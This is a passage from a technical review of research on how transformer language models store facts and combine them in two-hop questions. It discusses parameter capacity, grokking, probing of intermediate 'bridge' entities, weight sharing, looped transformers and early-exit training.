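Take 10,000 people and only the 17 relations. Each answer is one of 10,000 people, which takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, so the three algorithms need

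one table: 10,000 × 17 × 13.3 ≈ 2.3 million bits

two copies: 2 × 10,000 × 17 × 13.3 ≈ 4.5 million bits

full memorisation: 17 × 10,000 × 17 × 13.3 ≈ 38 million bits.

At 2 bits per parameter, these would fill about 1.1, 2.3 and 19 million parameters. The general formula adds the names and the properties:

entropy = N log₂ N₀ + k × N × (sum of log₂ Vₐ over all attributes a),

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (400 billion here) and Vₐ the number of possible values of attribute a. The multiplier k is 1 for one table, 2 for two copies and 17 for full memorisation. In the example, the names add the same 385,000 bits in each case.

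If a model with 2.3 million parameters answered all the questions correctly, full memorisation would require it to hold about 17 bits per parameter. That is several times more than anyone has measured, so we can rule it out. Two copies would require about 2 bits per parameter, which is close to the limit. One table would require only 1 bit, and capacity alone can't exclude it, because the model might be storing facts inefficiently. Ruling out one table therefore requires other evidence, as well as checking how consistently models of different sizes reach the limit for two copies.

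Most of the models were imperfect, so Johnston and colleagues also had to convert the models' loss on two-hop questions into a loss on single facts. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, it gets the whole question right with probability about p², plus a small chance of reaching the right answer through the wrong person. A two-hop probability of 0.81 therefore suggests about 0.9 per hop. They describe this conversion as very crude when the loss varies a lot between questions.

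### What the models' capacity and mistakes indicate

The measured capacity fitted two copies much better than the alternatives. For each dataset, the smallest models learned little more than to guess uniformly among the possible answers. As size increased, the memorised total, assuming two copies, rose almost to 2 bits per parameter and then levelled off as the models ran out of facts to learn. Models with 12 layers showed a similar but less consistent pattern, perhaps because Johnston and colleagues had tuned the training settings for 4 layers.

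When the models wrote out the bridge entity before answering, they learned more than they could have if they had stored the facts twice, and the total approached the prediction for one table. This shows that similar models can use their parameters more efficiently when writing out the name lets them look up the same facts again.

The algorithms also differ in which unseen questions they can answer. If Bob's mother is Alice, a model asked for Bob's mother's boss should succeed in the following cases.

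| What the training questions include | Full memorisation | Two copies | One table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other two-hop questions that begin with Bob's mother, and others that end with Alice's boss | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both facts, but at least one of them never in the position this question needs | No | No | Yes |

The last row distinguishes models with two copies of the facts from models with one table. A model with one table can learn who Alice's boss is from a one-hop question and then use that fact at any hop. A model with two copies has to learn the fact separately as a second hop, because training on first hops changes a different part of the network.

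To test these predictions, Johnston and colleagues removed particular people, relations or combinations from the two-hop training questions while keeping the corresponding one-hop questions. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could answer new combinations of hops they had practised. They failed whenever the removal affected one of the hops itself, as expected if each fact is stored twice. A model can therefore store a fact and still be unable to use it at the depth a question requires. Whether it can depends on the fact's position in the training questions.

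The results were less clear when the models wrote out their reasoning. A single table should allow correct answers in every case, but the models always failed on questions about a first person they had not seen in that position. They always succeeded when only the combination of bridge entity and attribute was missing from training, and results in other cases varied between training runs. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to assign low probability to certain names in certain positions, and that this sometimes outweighed the correct rule. So a model's capacity can match a particular algorithm even when its answers to new questions only partly support that algorithm.

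The probes gave no support for either account. In the largest model, a probe on the relation tokens in the last layer predicted the bridge entity with a loss of 3.81, compared with 6.47 for an uninformed guess. But a probe for an arbitrary relation of the first person did almost as well, with a loss of 3.82. The activations contained information about Bob's relations in general, but there was no sign that the model had singled out his mother. The bridge entity was also no easier to read in models that seemed to use two copies than in a model that seemed to memorise every answer.

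Johnston and colleagues call their capacity evidence inconclusive. They covered a limited range of datasets and model sizes, and they were testing two assumptions at once, the limit of 2 bits per parameter and the choice of algorithm. Their one-hop figure was about 1.6 bits per parameter, although earlier runs with 4 relations and different training settings had come closer to 2. If 1.6 is the right limit for the main experiment, counting two full copies gives a total slightly above it, at almost 2 bits, but counting one copy gives about 1 bit, which is further from the limit. The models may also have combined methods, for example by storing some two-hop answers directly alongside the tables. The gap between their loss on practised and new questions generally grew with model size, which weakly suggests that larger models used some of their extra capacity to store answers directly.

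### Whether a shortage of parameters leads to sharing

In one experiment, a shortage of parameters had the opposite effect to the one the hypothesis predicts. Johnston and colleagues gave each person 4 relations instead of 17 and kept the ratio at ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. With fewer relations there are fewer different two-hop questions, so each comes up more often. Improving the answer to a single two-hop question therefore reduced the total loss 2.5 times as much as improving the answer to a single one-hop question. With 17 relations the factor would have been 10/17, or about 0.6.

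The small models trained on these data learned two-hop answers individually, hardly learned the one-hop facts, and could not answer any of the new questions. They would have performed better by storing two copies of the fact table, which takes half as many bits as full memorisation when there are 4 relations. Johnston and colleagues think the models were trapped because they first filled their parameters with separate answers. Learning the one-hop facts would then have meant losing some of those answers and temporarily increasing the loss. The lack of spare parameters may have prevented training from reaching the more compact solution.

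Other experiments do suggest that models share more information between the things they store when they run out of capacity. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text and found that loss on new text started to improve only when the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. One explanation they mention is that a model that can no longer memorise examples individually has to share information between them. Basareh and colleagues found that models could memorise more facts for their size when some of the facts followed from two others, as who someone's grandmother is follows from who their mother is and who her mother is. But these models had a single layer, so the saving need not come from two lookups in sequence.

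But a model can also find a general rule when it has more than enough capacity to memorise its training data. Song and Ye trained small transformers on half of all possible division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after reaching a fixed prime, and tested them on the rest. Some models had more estimated capacity than they needed to memorise the training problems but still learned to solve the new ones without delay. Larger models memorised first and generalised later.

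Song and Ye explain this by speed. They measured how long each model took to learn the arithmetic and to memorise an equal amount of random labels. Larger models memorised faster because the same data occupied a smaller fraction of their capacity, and models began to consistently memorise first near the size at which memorising became faster than learning the rule. Their predictions of that size were typically about 48% too high. Still, their explanation means that small and large models differ in the order in which training finds solutions as well as in the pressure to save bits. An experiment on compression pressure would have to separate these two effects.

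### How an MLP can store facts so cheaply

Capacity measurements don't explain how a network fits so many facts into its weights. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this in *MLPs are Hebbians* by building an MLP that stores facts without training. They represent a fact as a pair of vectors, a key (for example, France) and a value (Paris). The MLP stores the fact if its output for that key matches the correct value better than any other value. The margin is the difference between the best and second-best match.

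The simplest memory of this kind, called Hebbian, adds every fact's contribution into one matrix. Given the key for France, it returns the value for Paris plus a little of every other value, in proportion to how closely that value's key resembles the key for France. If there are too many facts, these unwanted contributions can obscure the answer. Garcia and colleagues reduce them by building an MLP that approximately squares the similarity between keys, so that a similarity of 0.1 becomes 0.01 while a perfect match remains 1.

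For F facts, vectors of d dimensions and a hidden layer of m neurons, with the vectors pointing evenly in all directions, they show that

margin ≥ 1 − C √(F log F / (m d)),

where C is a constant. The number of parameters is proportional to m × d, so keeping the margin positive takes a number of parameters proportional to F log F. Storing ten times as many facts, 100,000 instead of 10,000, takes about 12.5 times as many parameters. No design could scale better if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, because choosing one of F values for each of F facts already takes F log₂ F bits.

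Facts can take so little space because they overlap in the same weights and don't each need a separate neuron. But the construction doesn't explain why the constant should be 2 bits. Its most compact version needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent, although an earlier construction needed 10 to 104 times as many as this version. The scaling result also counts parameters as exact numbers. With limited precision, the total number of bits grows by a further logarithmic factor.

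Inside a transformer, attention supplies the key, and irrelevant tokens make that key imprecise, so a barely positive margin is not enough. With a larger margin, the constructed MLPs worked in a one-layer transformer and kept the same scaling. Garcia and colleagues also changed the model's facts by replacing one trained MLP with another. After they edited 10% of the facts this way, the model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines accuracy on the edited and unedited facts.

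The researchers in this experiment put all the facts in one replaceable part, but trained models may organise them differently. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without any MLPs could still store close to 2 bits per parameter if trained for long enough, so attention can also hold facts. They also report, without giving the details, that removing the last layer of a nearly full model can destroy much more than that layer's share of the facts. A fact may therefore depend on weights in several layers.

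The construction works at any layer, low or high, where attention can deliver a suitable key. Garcia and colleagues leave multi-hop recall and networks with several layers to future work. A straightforward extension to two-hop questions would put one such MLP above another, which is the two-copy arrangement. The parameter count would be the same whether the copies were in layers 3 and 4 of a 40-layer model or in layers 20 and 39.

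## Training small models on two-step questions to see which layers hold the intermediate fact

Capacity measurements can suggest that a network stores each fact twice, but they can't show which layers hold the copies or where the bridge entity appears. To find out, researchers train small transformers on invented facts and read the activations at intervals during training. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that most of this work follows.

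The training data had 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 random relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. Each entity and each relation is one token, so "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" becomes the three tokens Bob, mother, boss. The network has 8 layers and the same basic design as GPT-2. During training it saw every single fact, but only 95% of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. We call these practised facts and the other 5% unpractised.

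### How long training changes the route to an answer

After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly. Until then, its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had never exceeded 9.2%, so it had mostly memorised the answers. With about 50 times as much training, that accuracy rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. On questions that combine two unpractised facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

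Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to see how the fully trained model answers. By layer 5, it encodes Bob's mother, Alice, at the token "mother". At the token "boss", layer 5 still encodes the relation. Layers 6 to 8 then combine Alice with that relation to find Mary.

They also used activation patching to test whether the answer depends on the layer-5 state that encodes Alice. They replaced this state with the one from a question that has another relation in place of "mother". This had little effect on the answer when the model had only just fitted its training data, but the effect grew considerably during grokking. Throughout this period, they could read Alice from the layer-5 state with the logit lens. The model therefore encoded the bridge entity before its answers depended on it, and the long training mainly added the second hop.

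Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a very similar 8-layer model for 3.5 million steps and examined it at several stages. At an early checkpoint, the final answer was already prominent while the bridge entity was still unclear, which again suggests memorised answers. Once the model began to generalise, the bridge entity appeared in layer 5, and it was still there at the end of training, many steps later. Layer 5 is not one of the first layers, though it leaves three layers for the second hop.

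Long training can also make the encoding more complete. In a variant where each entity had a first and a last name, Wang and colleagues trained a probe to read the bridge entity's last name from layer 5. The probe's accuracy rose to 100% during grokking.

### Why a penalty on weight size could replace memorised answers

Wang and colleagues explain grokking by counting the items each method must store. One of their main experiments had 7.2 two-hop training questions for each practised fact, or 273,600 in total. Memorising everything means storing those answers and the 40,000 single facts, or 313,600 items. The two-stage method stores the 40,000 single facts in the lower layers and a second copy of the 38,000 practised facts in the upper layers, or 78,000 items. This is the same duplicate storage that Johnston and colleagues measured in bits.

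Adding two-hop questions gives a model more to memorise but hardly affects the two-stage method. As this explanation predicts, models generalised sooner when the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts was higher. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data. However, the training questions at that ratio covered about 95% of all possible combinations of practised facts, so few were left to generalise to.

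A shortage of parameters can't be what favours the two-stage method here. A network of this shape has about 57 million parameters besides its token table. Each answer is one of 2,000 entities, which takes about 11 bits, so all 313,600 items take roughly 3.4 million bits. Even at 1 bit per parameter, the model could memorise them more than 15 times over. Weight decay is an obvious alternative, because it acts whether or not space is short. Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made grokking faster, but they compared how quickly accuracy rose, not the layer in which the bridge entity appeared.

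In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give the clearest account of how weight decay could have this effect. They use "circuit" to mean any mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into outputs, and call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights.

Suppose a memorising circuit and a general one give equally confident answers to the training questions, but their squared weights sum to 100 and 40 respectively (invented numbers). Replacing the memorising circuit with the general one leaves the prediction loss unchanged and cuts the weight-decay penalty by 60%. Gradient descent can do this gradually, strengthening the general circuit while weakening the memorising one. The delay occurs because the network learns the general circuit more slowly.

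Varma and colleagues simulated this competition with two lookup tables and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each. Performance on new questions never improved when they made the general table less efficient than the memorising one. When the network learned both tables at the same speed, performance on new questions improved without a delay.

Varma and colleagues then tested the account on real networks, mostly one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks that memorised random labels needed larger weights to give equally confident answers, while networks that had learned the general method did not. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size. To test this, they took networks with perfect test accuracy and continued training them on a small part of the data. When that part was small enough, test accuracy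 fell almost to zero. This happened at the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay. Stronger decay may therefore bring a network to the more efficient circuit sooner without changing which circuit that is.

Wang and colleagues found that when they added entities but kept the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts constant, models did not generalise any sooner relative to how fast they fitted the training data. This seems to conflict with a critical dataset size, but the tasks differ. A general method for addition can solve extra problems without storing anything new, whereas every new person comes with facts that even the two-stage method has to store. Adding people therefore increases the storage needed for memorising the answers and for the two-stage method in the same proportion.

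Grokking also occurs without weight decay, though usually more slowly, so circuit efficiency under weight decay is an incomplete explanation. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits. They leave out other constraints, such as narrow activations. Their main experiments used one-layer networks, so they provide no evidence about depth. Circuit efficiency can explain why a network would replace 273,600 memorised answers with a second table of facts, but not why it would find Alice in layer 2 instead of layer 5, unless doing so needs smaller weights.

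*Understanding Residual Stream Compression, Expansion, and Complexity Through Erank* (Kang, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, provides a little evidence on depth, also from modular addition. Kang measured the effective rank of the residual stream, which is roughly the number of directions over which the activations are spread. During grokking, the activations became much more compressed in late layers than in early ones. When Kang froze the first layer's weights, the network still grokked and the compression moved to later layers. These results don't support the idea that compression belongs in the first layers. But modular addition requires no stored facts about people, and Kang observed compression during training rather than varying the pressure to compress.

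### Why the second hop depends on practice

Wang and colleagues tested only questions in which both facts were practised or both were unpractised. Zhang and colleagues also tested mixed questions, and found that success eventually depended only on whether the second hop was practised. Their model eventually answered all new combinations of practised facts. Later in training, it also answered more than 80% of questions with an unpractised first hop and a practised second hop. When the second hop was unpractised, accuracy stayed close to zero, whether or not the first hop was practised.

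*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) likewise reports that models must see specific kinds of two-hop question in training to generalise to new second hops. Training on single facts sped up learning but was not necessary.

To find out why the first hop succeeds, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model encodes Alice the same way regardless of which fact leads to her. Suppose Alice is both Bob's mother and Carol's aunt. They took the layer-5 state from the single fact "Carol's aunt" and copied it into the question about Bob's mother's boss. If the model has one reusable encoding of Alice, it should still answer Mary. The model could also answer Mary if it had already encoded her at the token "boss", so they replaced the state at that token with one from a question with a different answer. They also replaced Alice's encoding with random noise, and accuracy dropped.

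Early in training, copying Alice's encoding from another fact usually failed. Copying from practised facts began to work as the model learned to answer new combinations of them. Copying from unpractised facts began to work later, as the model improved on questions with an unpractised first hop. The match in timing is only a correlation, but the successful copies are direct evidence that the upper layers can look up Alice's boss from an encoding produced by a different fact about her.

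The second hop fails for a different reason. When the model trains on the single fact that Alice's boss is Mary, its lower layers look up Mary and encode her by layer 5. The upper layers only have to turn this encoding into an output, so they aren't trained to look up Alice's boss from an encoding of Alice. They learn that only from two-hop questions that use this fact as the second hop.

Two tests support this diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues first fitted a linear map from each layer's activations to those of the last layer. For single facts, the map from layer 5 reproduced the final activations almost perfectly, as expected if the upper layers only convert a finished answer. For two-hop questions, the fit at layer 5 was much worse. They also blocked attention between tokens in three neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy on single facts but reduced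 it almost to zero on two-hop questions, because Alice's encoding at "mother" could no longer reach the token "boss".

Wang and colleagues explain the failure slightly differently, saying that the upper layers hold no copy of the unpractised facts. The two explanations are hard to separate for random facts, because even with a general lookup skill, the upper layers could not identify Alice's boss unless their weights also stored the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained layers 6 to 8 further on the unpractised facts, without showing the model any two-hop questions about them. They gave these layers the layer-5 encodings of an entity and a relation, such as Alice and boss, along with the correct answer. Accuracy improved substantially on the questions the model had previously failed. The extra training took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original run. It gave the upper layers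 both practice and a second copy of the facts, so the improvement is consistent with either explanation.

### Storing a fact only once

A model can answer some questions that need two facts without storing those facts twice. To answer "Is Bob younger than Carol?", for example, it can look up both ages at the same time. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on comparisons like this. After grokking, it encoded both values by layer 5 and compared them in the upper layers. It also handled facts that had never appeared in a training comparison, because it retrieved them from the lower layers like any others. Unlike in the two-hop task, the encodings of the intermediate facts became clearer during grokking.

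In a harder version, Wang and colleagues withheld 2,000 of the values and gave the model about 108,000 comparisons that involved them. The model inferred and stored most of these intermediate facts, though they never appeared in its training data, and compared the people concerned with 99.3% accuracy. Storing 2,000 values takes far less capacity than memorising every comparison.

For questions whose steps must happen in order, a network can store its facts once if it uses the same weights twice. Wang and colleagues gave the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four, and their model slowly learned to answer questions made from two unpractised facts. Zhang and colleagues did the same with all four types of question:

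| First hop | Second hop | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised, new combination | 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Almost 0% | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Almost 0% | 84% |

Elsewhere in their paper, Zhang and colleagues report shared-weight scores of 80% and 60% for the second and last rows, so the exact gains are uncertain. The improvement on unpractised second hops is large with either set of scores.

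Sharing weights helps because the upper layers then contain whatever the lower layers have learned, including who Alice's boss is. But the lower layers learned to look up her boss from the token "Alice", so the encoding of Alice that enters the upper layers has to resemble that token. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) between the layer-5 encoding of a bridge entity and the layer-1 encoding of the same entity as an input token. It was about 0 with separate weights and 0.81 with shared weights.

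However, storing facts only once did not move the intermediate fact to an earlier layer. The second hop still began in layer 6 in the shared-weight model, as it did with separate weights, even though that model has about half as many independent weights and avoids the duplicate storage.

It may also be possible to train the resemblance between input and output directly. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds a training task in which the model receives a bridge entity and must output the same entity. A model can otherwise learn each set of single facts with unrelated features. Models trained on this task could combine facts that had never appeared together in two-hop training questions.

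A model may not need grokking to reach the bridge entity. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, studied another transformer with shared weights. When they trained it on two-hop questions about only some of the facts, it took more than a million steps to answer questions about the rest reliably. When the training questions used every fact as both the first and second hop, the model used the bridge entity in all its correct answers within 300,000 steps. In their view, long training gradually connects more facts to a route that the model establishes early.

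In another run, He and colleagues had the model practise the previously unpractised facts, but only as second hops. Accuracy on new questions still rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the logit lens showed no correct bridge entity in the middle layers. The entity may have been there in a form the lens couldn't detect. But this model was worse at combining new facts with old ones, which suggests that it answered in some other way. So a late rise in accuracy is not enough to show that a model uses the bridge entity to answer.

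### Facts learned by fine-tuning larger models

Larger models often fail to combine facts they have learned separately, a problem sometimes called the two-hop curse. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models on invented facts about people's spouses and the spouses' birth cities. They also trained the models on two-hop questions for 450 people and held back the questions for another 243 for testing. The models learned the single facts and could combine them if they wrote out the spouse's name first. Otherwise, they did no better than chance on the test questions.

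A model has to look up the spouse before the birthplace, so Balesni and colleagues suspected that it might have stored the two facts in the wrong order. They trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the spouses and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. Accuracy stayed near chance. This is what we would expect from Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis, because the later layers had still learned the birthplaces from sentences that contained the spouse's name, rather than from an encoding produced by earlier layers.

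Balesni and colleagues then rewarded Llama for encoding the spouse in layer 10 of 32, at the last token of the phrase that described the person. This is close to a direct test of whether forcing a model to encode a fact in an early layer helps it use the fact. Llama learned to produce the right encoding for the training questions but not for new ones, and its two-hop accuracy did not improve. The extra reward also did not depend on whether later layers used the encoding.

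The models did better when one of the facts came from pretraining. For example, after Llama learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes answer who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, compared with about 65% of the corresponding single questions about the real entities. This resembles the small models' success with a new first hop and a familiar second hop, although Llama had no two-hop practice during this fine-tuning.

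Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns to encode the bridge entity as an output when it learns the first fact, and as an input when it learns the second. The two encodings may not match. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested a version of this idea by fine-tuning pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models could almost always state the new fact, but correctly answered only about 30% of questions that used it as a first hop, such as who leads the person's country.

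Shi copied the original model's encoding of the new country's name into the question, at the phrase that refers to the country. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from 21–28% to about 55%, so the second hop still worked when given a usable encoding. Shi then added a training term that pulls the phrase's encoding towards the original model's encoding of the name. The resulting model scored 71% on two-hop questions, compared with 54% for the original model with its original facts. In the same comparison, the training rewards designed by Balesni and colleagues gave no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. The second hop therefore depends on an encoding in the right form, and getting the entity's name to appear in a middle layer does not guarantee one.

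### From random facts to real text

When the facts are random, nothing about Bob predicts his mother's boss, so a model that correctly answers a new question about her boss must have combined two facts: who Bob's mother is and who her boss is. Researchers can also choose exactly which facts appear in two-hop training questions, which no one can do for the text used to pretrain a large model. These experiments therefore give good evidence that a transformer can develop a reusable encoding of an intermediate fact, and that the training data affect whether it does.

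The small models are a poor guide to how often models learn, in ordinary pretraining, to answer two-step questions through a bridge entity, the person or thing that links the two facts. Real facts are related, so a model may predict where someone works from where they live without identifying the person. The answer to a two-step question may also have appeared in a single document in a large model's training data. When Balesni and colleagues put both invented facts in the same training document, Llama's accuracy rose above chance, perhaps because it learned a direct link from the first person to the final answer. Correct answers about real people are therefore weaker evidence that a model used a bridge entity than correct answers from the small models.

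Failures can also be misleading, because a model may have had too little practice at combining facts. The small models that generalised had at least several two-hop questions for each practised fact, whereas Balesni and colleagues gave each bridge entity only one. They acknowledge that this may have been too few to make a two-stage method worth learning, and that it is unclear how much practice ordinary text provides. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) tries to provide more practice by adding generated training data to questions based on Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues also tested their shared-weight model on natural-language facts from Wikidata. It scored 79% when only the second hop was unpractised and 66% when both were, so the benefit of sharing weights doesn't depend entirely on using random facts.

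Small and large models may struggle with new facts for different reasons. After He and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on new facts, the models could often use those facts as first hops but not as second hops. In Shi's experiments on pretrained models, new facts caused trouble as first hops, while the models' older knowledge still worked as second hops. We therefore can't assume that models trained on a wide range of text fail in the same way as the small ones.

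The two-hop design also leaves out the case where the hypothesis predicts the largest saving, which is when several later steps in one question depend on the same bridge entity. Each question uses the bridge entity once, to find Alice's boss or her birthday but not both. A model can still save weights by using the same encoding of Alice across many questions.

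## Changing the training signal or the architecture to bring facts forward

Massoli and colleagues varied how many facts the same kind of network had to store and how early in its processing the training rewarded a correct answer. Storing more facts made them readable later in processing, whereas rewarding early answers made nearly all of them readable after a single loop.

The researchers trained looped transformers on invented biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Each model ran a single block of 11 layers either 4 or 8 times. In the main experiment, training rewarded only the answer after the last loop.

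To follow the retrieval, they measured the readable bits after each loop t:

M(t) = H₀ − CE(t).

The calculation resembles the one for memorised bits, but uses a readout's predictions from the activations after a given loop. H₀ is the entropy of the attribute (7.64 bits for a birth city), and CE(t) is the readout's cross-entropy, or average loss in bits. As before, guessing evenly scores zero, and confident wrong answers score below zero.

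The main readout was a tuned lens fitted separately at each loop. Massoli and colleagues fitted it on 60% of the people and tested it on another 35%, whom the model had learned about but the lens had not seen. On the remaining 5%, whom neither the model nor the lens had seen, the lens did worse than uniform guessing at every depth. The lens is therefore unlikely to have supplied the facts itself.

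### More facts take longer to retrieve

In the 4-loop models, an average of 5.67 bits per attribute were readable through the lens after the first loop with 20,000 people to remember, and 1.21 bits with 50,000. With 100,000 people, the lens did slightly worse than guessing. Yet all three models ended with 8.93 of a possible 9.32 bits. They reached 95% of their final score after about 2, 3 and 3.8 of the 4 loops, respectively. Massoli and colleagues print these values as 0.50, 0.74 and 0.94 with a percent sign, but they are fractions of the total number of loops.

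Models with 8 loops reached the same point after 0.48, 0.69 and 0.84 of their loops, so they took nearly twice as many loops to get there. Retrieval therefore doesn't take a fixed number of loops but spreads out when a model has more of them, as expected if it only has to finish by the last layer.

At first sight, looped models retrieve facts much earlier than a model that runs the same 11 layers once. The table shows the depth at which half of the final information was readable and, in brackets, roughly how many layers had run by then.

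| People | Run once | Run 4 times | Run 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 65% (7) | at most 25% (11) | 23% (20) |
| 50,000 | 83% (9) | 40% (18) | 42% (37) |
| 100,000 | 92% (10) | 65% (29) | 61% (54) |

The percentages fall with looping, but the layer counts rise. For 100,000 people, the single-pass model needed about 10 layers and the 8-loop model about 54. The looped models were early only relative to their greater depth.

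Massoli and colleagues also trained stacks of 44 or 88 separate layers, matching the number of layers a text passes through in the looped models. In these stacks, half of the information became readable only after 81–88% of the depth. The figure rose to 93–99% when they narrowed the stacks to about the looped models' parameter count. At equal depth, looped models therefore retrieve facts earlier. A likely reason is that every loop passes through all the weights that store facts, so the lookup can start in the first loop. A stack of separate layers can store its facts near the end, and nothing in its training discourages this.

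It is less clear whether a shortage of parameters causes the delay. By Allen-Zhu and Li's method, the facts about 100,000 people come to nearly 6 million bits, or about 1.2 bits for each of the looped model's 4.9 million parameters outside its token table, so it is not clear that the model was full. Models with more people to learn also trained for more steps, because every biography appeared 350 times. Adding people caused no delay in the full-width 88-layer stack, which has eight times as many parameters. This suggests that the amount of material matters only relative to the size of the model.

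The single-pass models include a test with a real shortage of storage. Readable bits first rose above zero at layer 3 for 20,000 people, layer 5 for 50,000, layer 7 for 100,000 and layer 8 for 200,000. They also first appeared at layer 8 for 500,000 people, although that dataset did not fit and the model ended with only 4.06 of the 9.32 bits. These are single training runs, but neither set of results shows that a shortage of storage moves facts to earlier layers.

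Interference between facts that share the same weights may explain the delay, since a model that stores more of them may need more layers to single out the right one. No one has tested this on these models.

### Rewarding a correct answer after every loop

Massoli and colleagues then trained a twin of each of eight models. The twins differed in number of people, block size and number of loops. Their training loss was averaged over all loops, and each loop had its own normalisation step before the shared output step. After the first loop, every twin's own readout gave 8.89 to 8.90 bits, within 0.02 of its final score. The ordinary models needed 2.0 to 6.8 loops to reach 95% of their final score, even with a tuned lens.

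The new readouts appear to do more than expose an answer that the ordinary models already encode after the first loop in a form their output step can't use. A tuned lens, which can correct for many differences in form, read at most 5.3 bits after the first loop in the ordinary models, but over 8.9 in the twins.

The second measurement, which uses no readout, tests how strongly the activations cluster by correct answer, compared with random groups of people. For 100,000 people, this clustering reached the halfway point of its rise at 72% of the depth in the ordinary 4-loop model and 64% in the 8-loop model. In the twins, it reached that point by the end of the first loop. The activations themselves had changed, although both measurements could miss a nonlinear encoding.

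The evidence for earlier encoding is therefore good, but it does not show that the twins reorganised the facts in their weights. Every loop uses the same weights, and a single-pass model with the same block already has to retrieve everything within 11 layers. The reward seems to have made the 8-loop model behave like the single-pass model in its first loop, then preserve the answer through the other seven. The model now had to have the answer by layer 11 instead of layer 88, and it did. Because the measurements come only at the end of each loop, they can't show whether it retrieved any facts before layer 11.

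The twins lost very little by answering early on this task. Their final scores differed from those of ordinary models by less than 0.011 bits. The 100,000-person twins were about 80% accurate, and stopping them after one loop reduced this by 0.08 percentage points with 4 loops and 0.5 points with 8. The ordinary models were confidently wrong early on. When stopped as soon as they gave their answer a probability of 50%, they ran 1.2 to 1.3 loops on average and were right at most 4% of the time. Massoli and colleagues changed the reward and the readouts together, with one run per version, so they can't say how much each contributed.

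### Whether later steps use what earlier loops encoded

Experiments on single facts, such as a person's birth city, can't test reuse because the model doesn't need the fact for any later step. Massoli and colleagues therefore studied chains of facts in a looped transformer released by Kohli and colleagues. The model runs a block of four layers six times and stores about 2,000 facts that link 200 entities. Each question gives the first entity and a list of relations, such as "Bob, mother, boss, neighbour", and training rewards only the last entity in the chain.

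Probes found the intermediate entities in the order of the chain, with later ones appearing after more loops. To test whether the model uses them, Massoli and colleagues took chains of ten relations and found the furthest entity the model had reliably encoded by the start of a loop. They replaced part of the activations encoding this entity with the same part from a chain that had reached a different entity but had the same relations left to follow. This part covered 199 of the 768 dimensions at one token, chosen because the probes used them to tell entities apart.

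If the model continues from the encoded entity, the replacement should switch its answer to that of the other chain. This happened in 79–97% of cases for replacements at loops 2 to 5, compared with 10–21% when replacing a random part of equal size. For replacements at loops 2 to 4, the next two entities of the other chain were usually readable after one more loop, so the replacement had also changed the intermediate steps.

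They also copied from chains that had reached the same entity by a different route. The model still gave its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases, so the later steps depend on which entity the model has reached, however it got there. This is strong evidence that these steps use a common encoding, though all of it comes from one model trained on artificial facts.

The same research provides a weaker test of rewarding speed. Kohli and colleagues trained a second version with a random number of loops, between 2 and 8, so that it sometimes had to answer after very few. It solved most six-step chains after 2 loops, whereas the fixed version needed 4, but it had also practised on longer chains. When Massoli and colleagues trained both versions on chains of up to 13 steps, the random-loop version needed at most one loop fewer on short chains and up to one more on the longest. Further training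 on chains of up to 19 steps made the random-loop models faster. Having to fit more steps into the available loops may therefore have mattered more than varying the number of loops, although the extra training time could also explain the improvement.

### Early exits in ordinary transformers

Engineers use a similar reward in ordinary transformers to save computation. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) first examined how a 32-layer Llama model completed a piece of code. Its predicted token stopped changing after 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect rule for when to stop could save only about a quarter of the computation. For one token, the model's top prediction was already the correct word, "range", at layer 7, but it changed between layers 22 and 26 before returning to "range". Elhoushi and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not reward a network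 for reaching its final prediction early.

Their training method has two parts. Layer dropout skips layers at random, never the first one and increasingly often towards the last, so that the model learns to rely less on its late layers. The early-exit loss applies the model's output step to the result of each layer and adds up the errors:

total loss = w₁ × loss after layer 1 + w₂ × loss after layer 2 + … .

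The weights w add up to 1 and are larger for later layers, where predicting is easier. After training, the model can draft several tokens with its first layers and then check them all at once with the remaining layers. This made text generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast, depending on the task.

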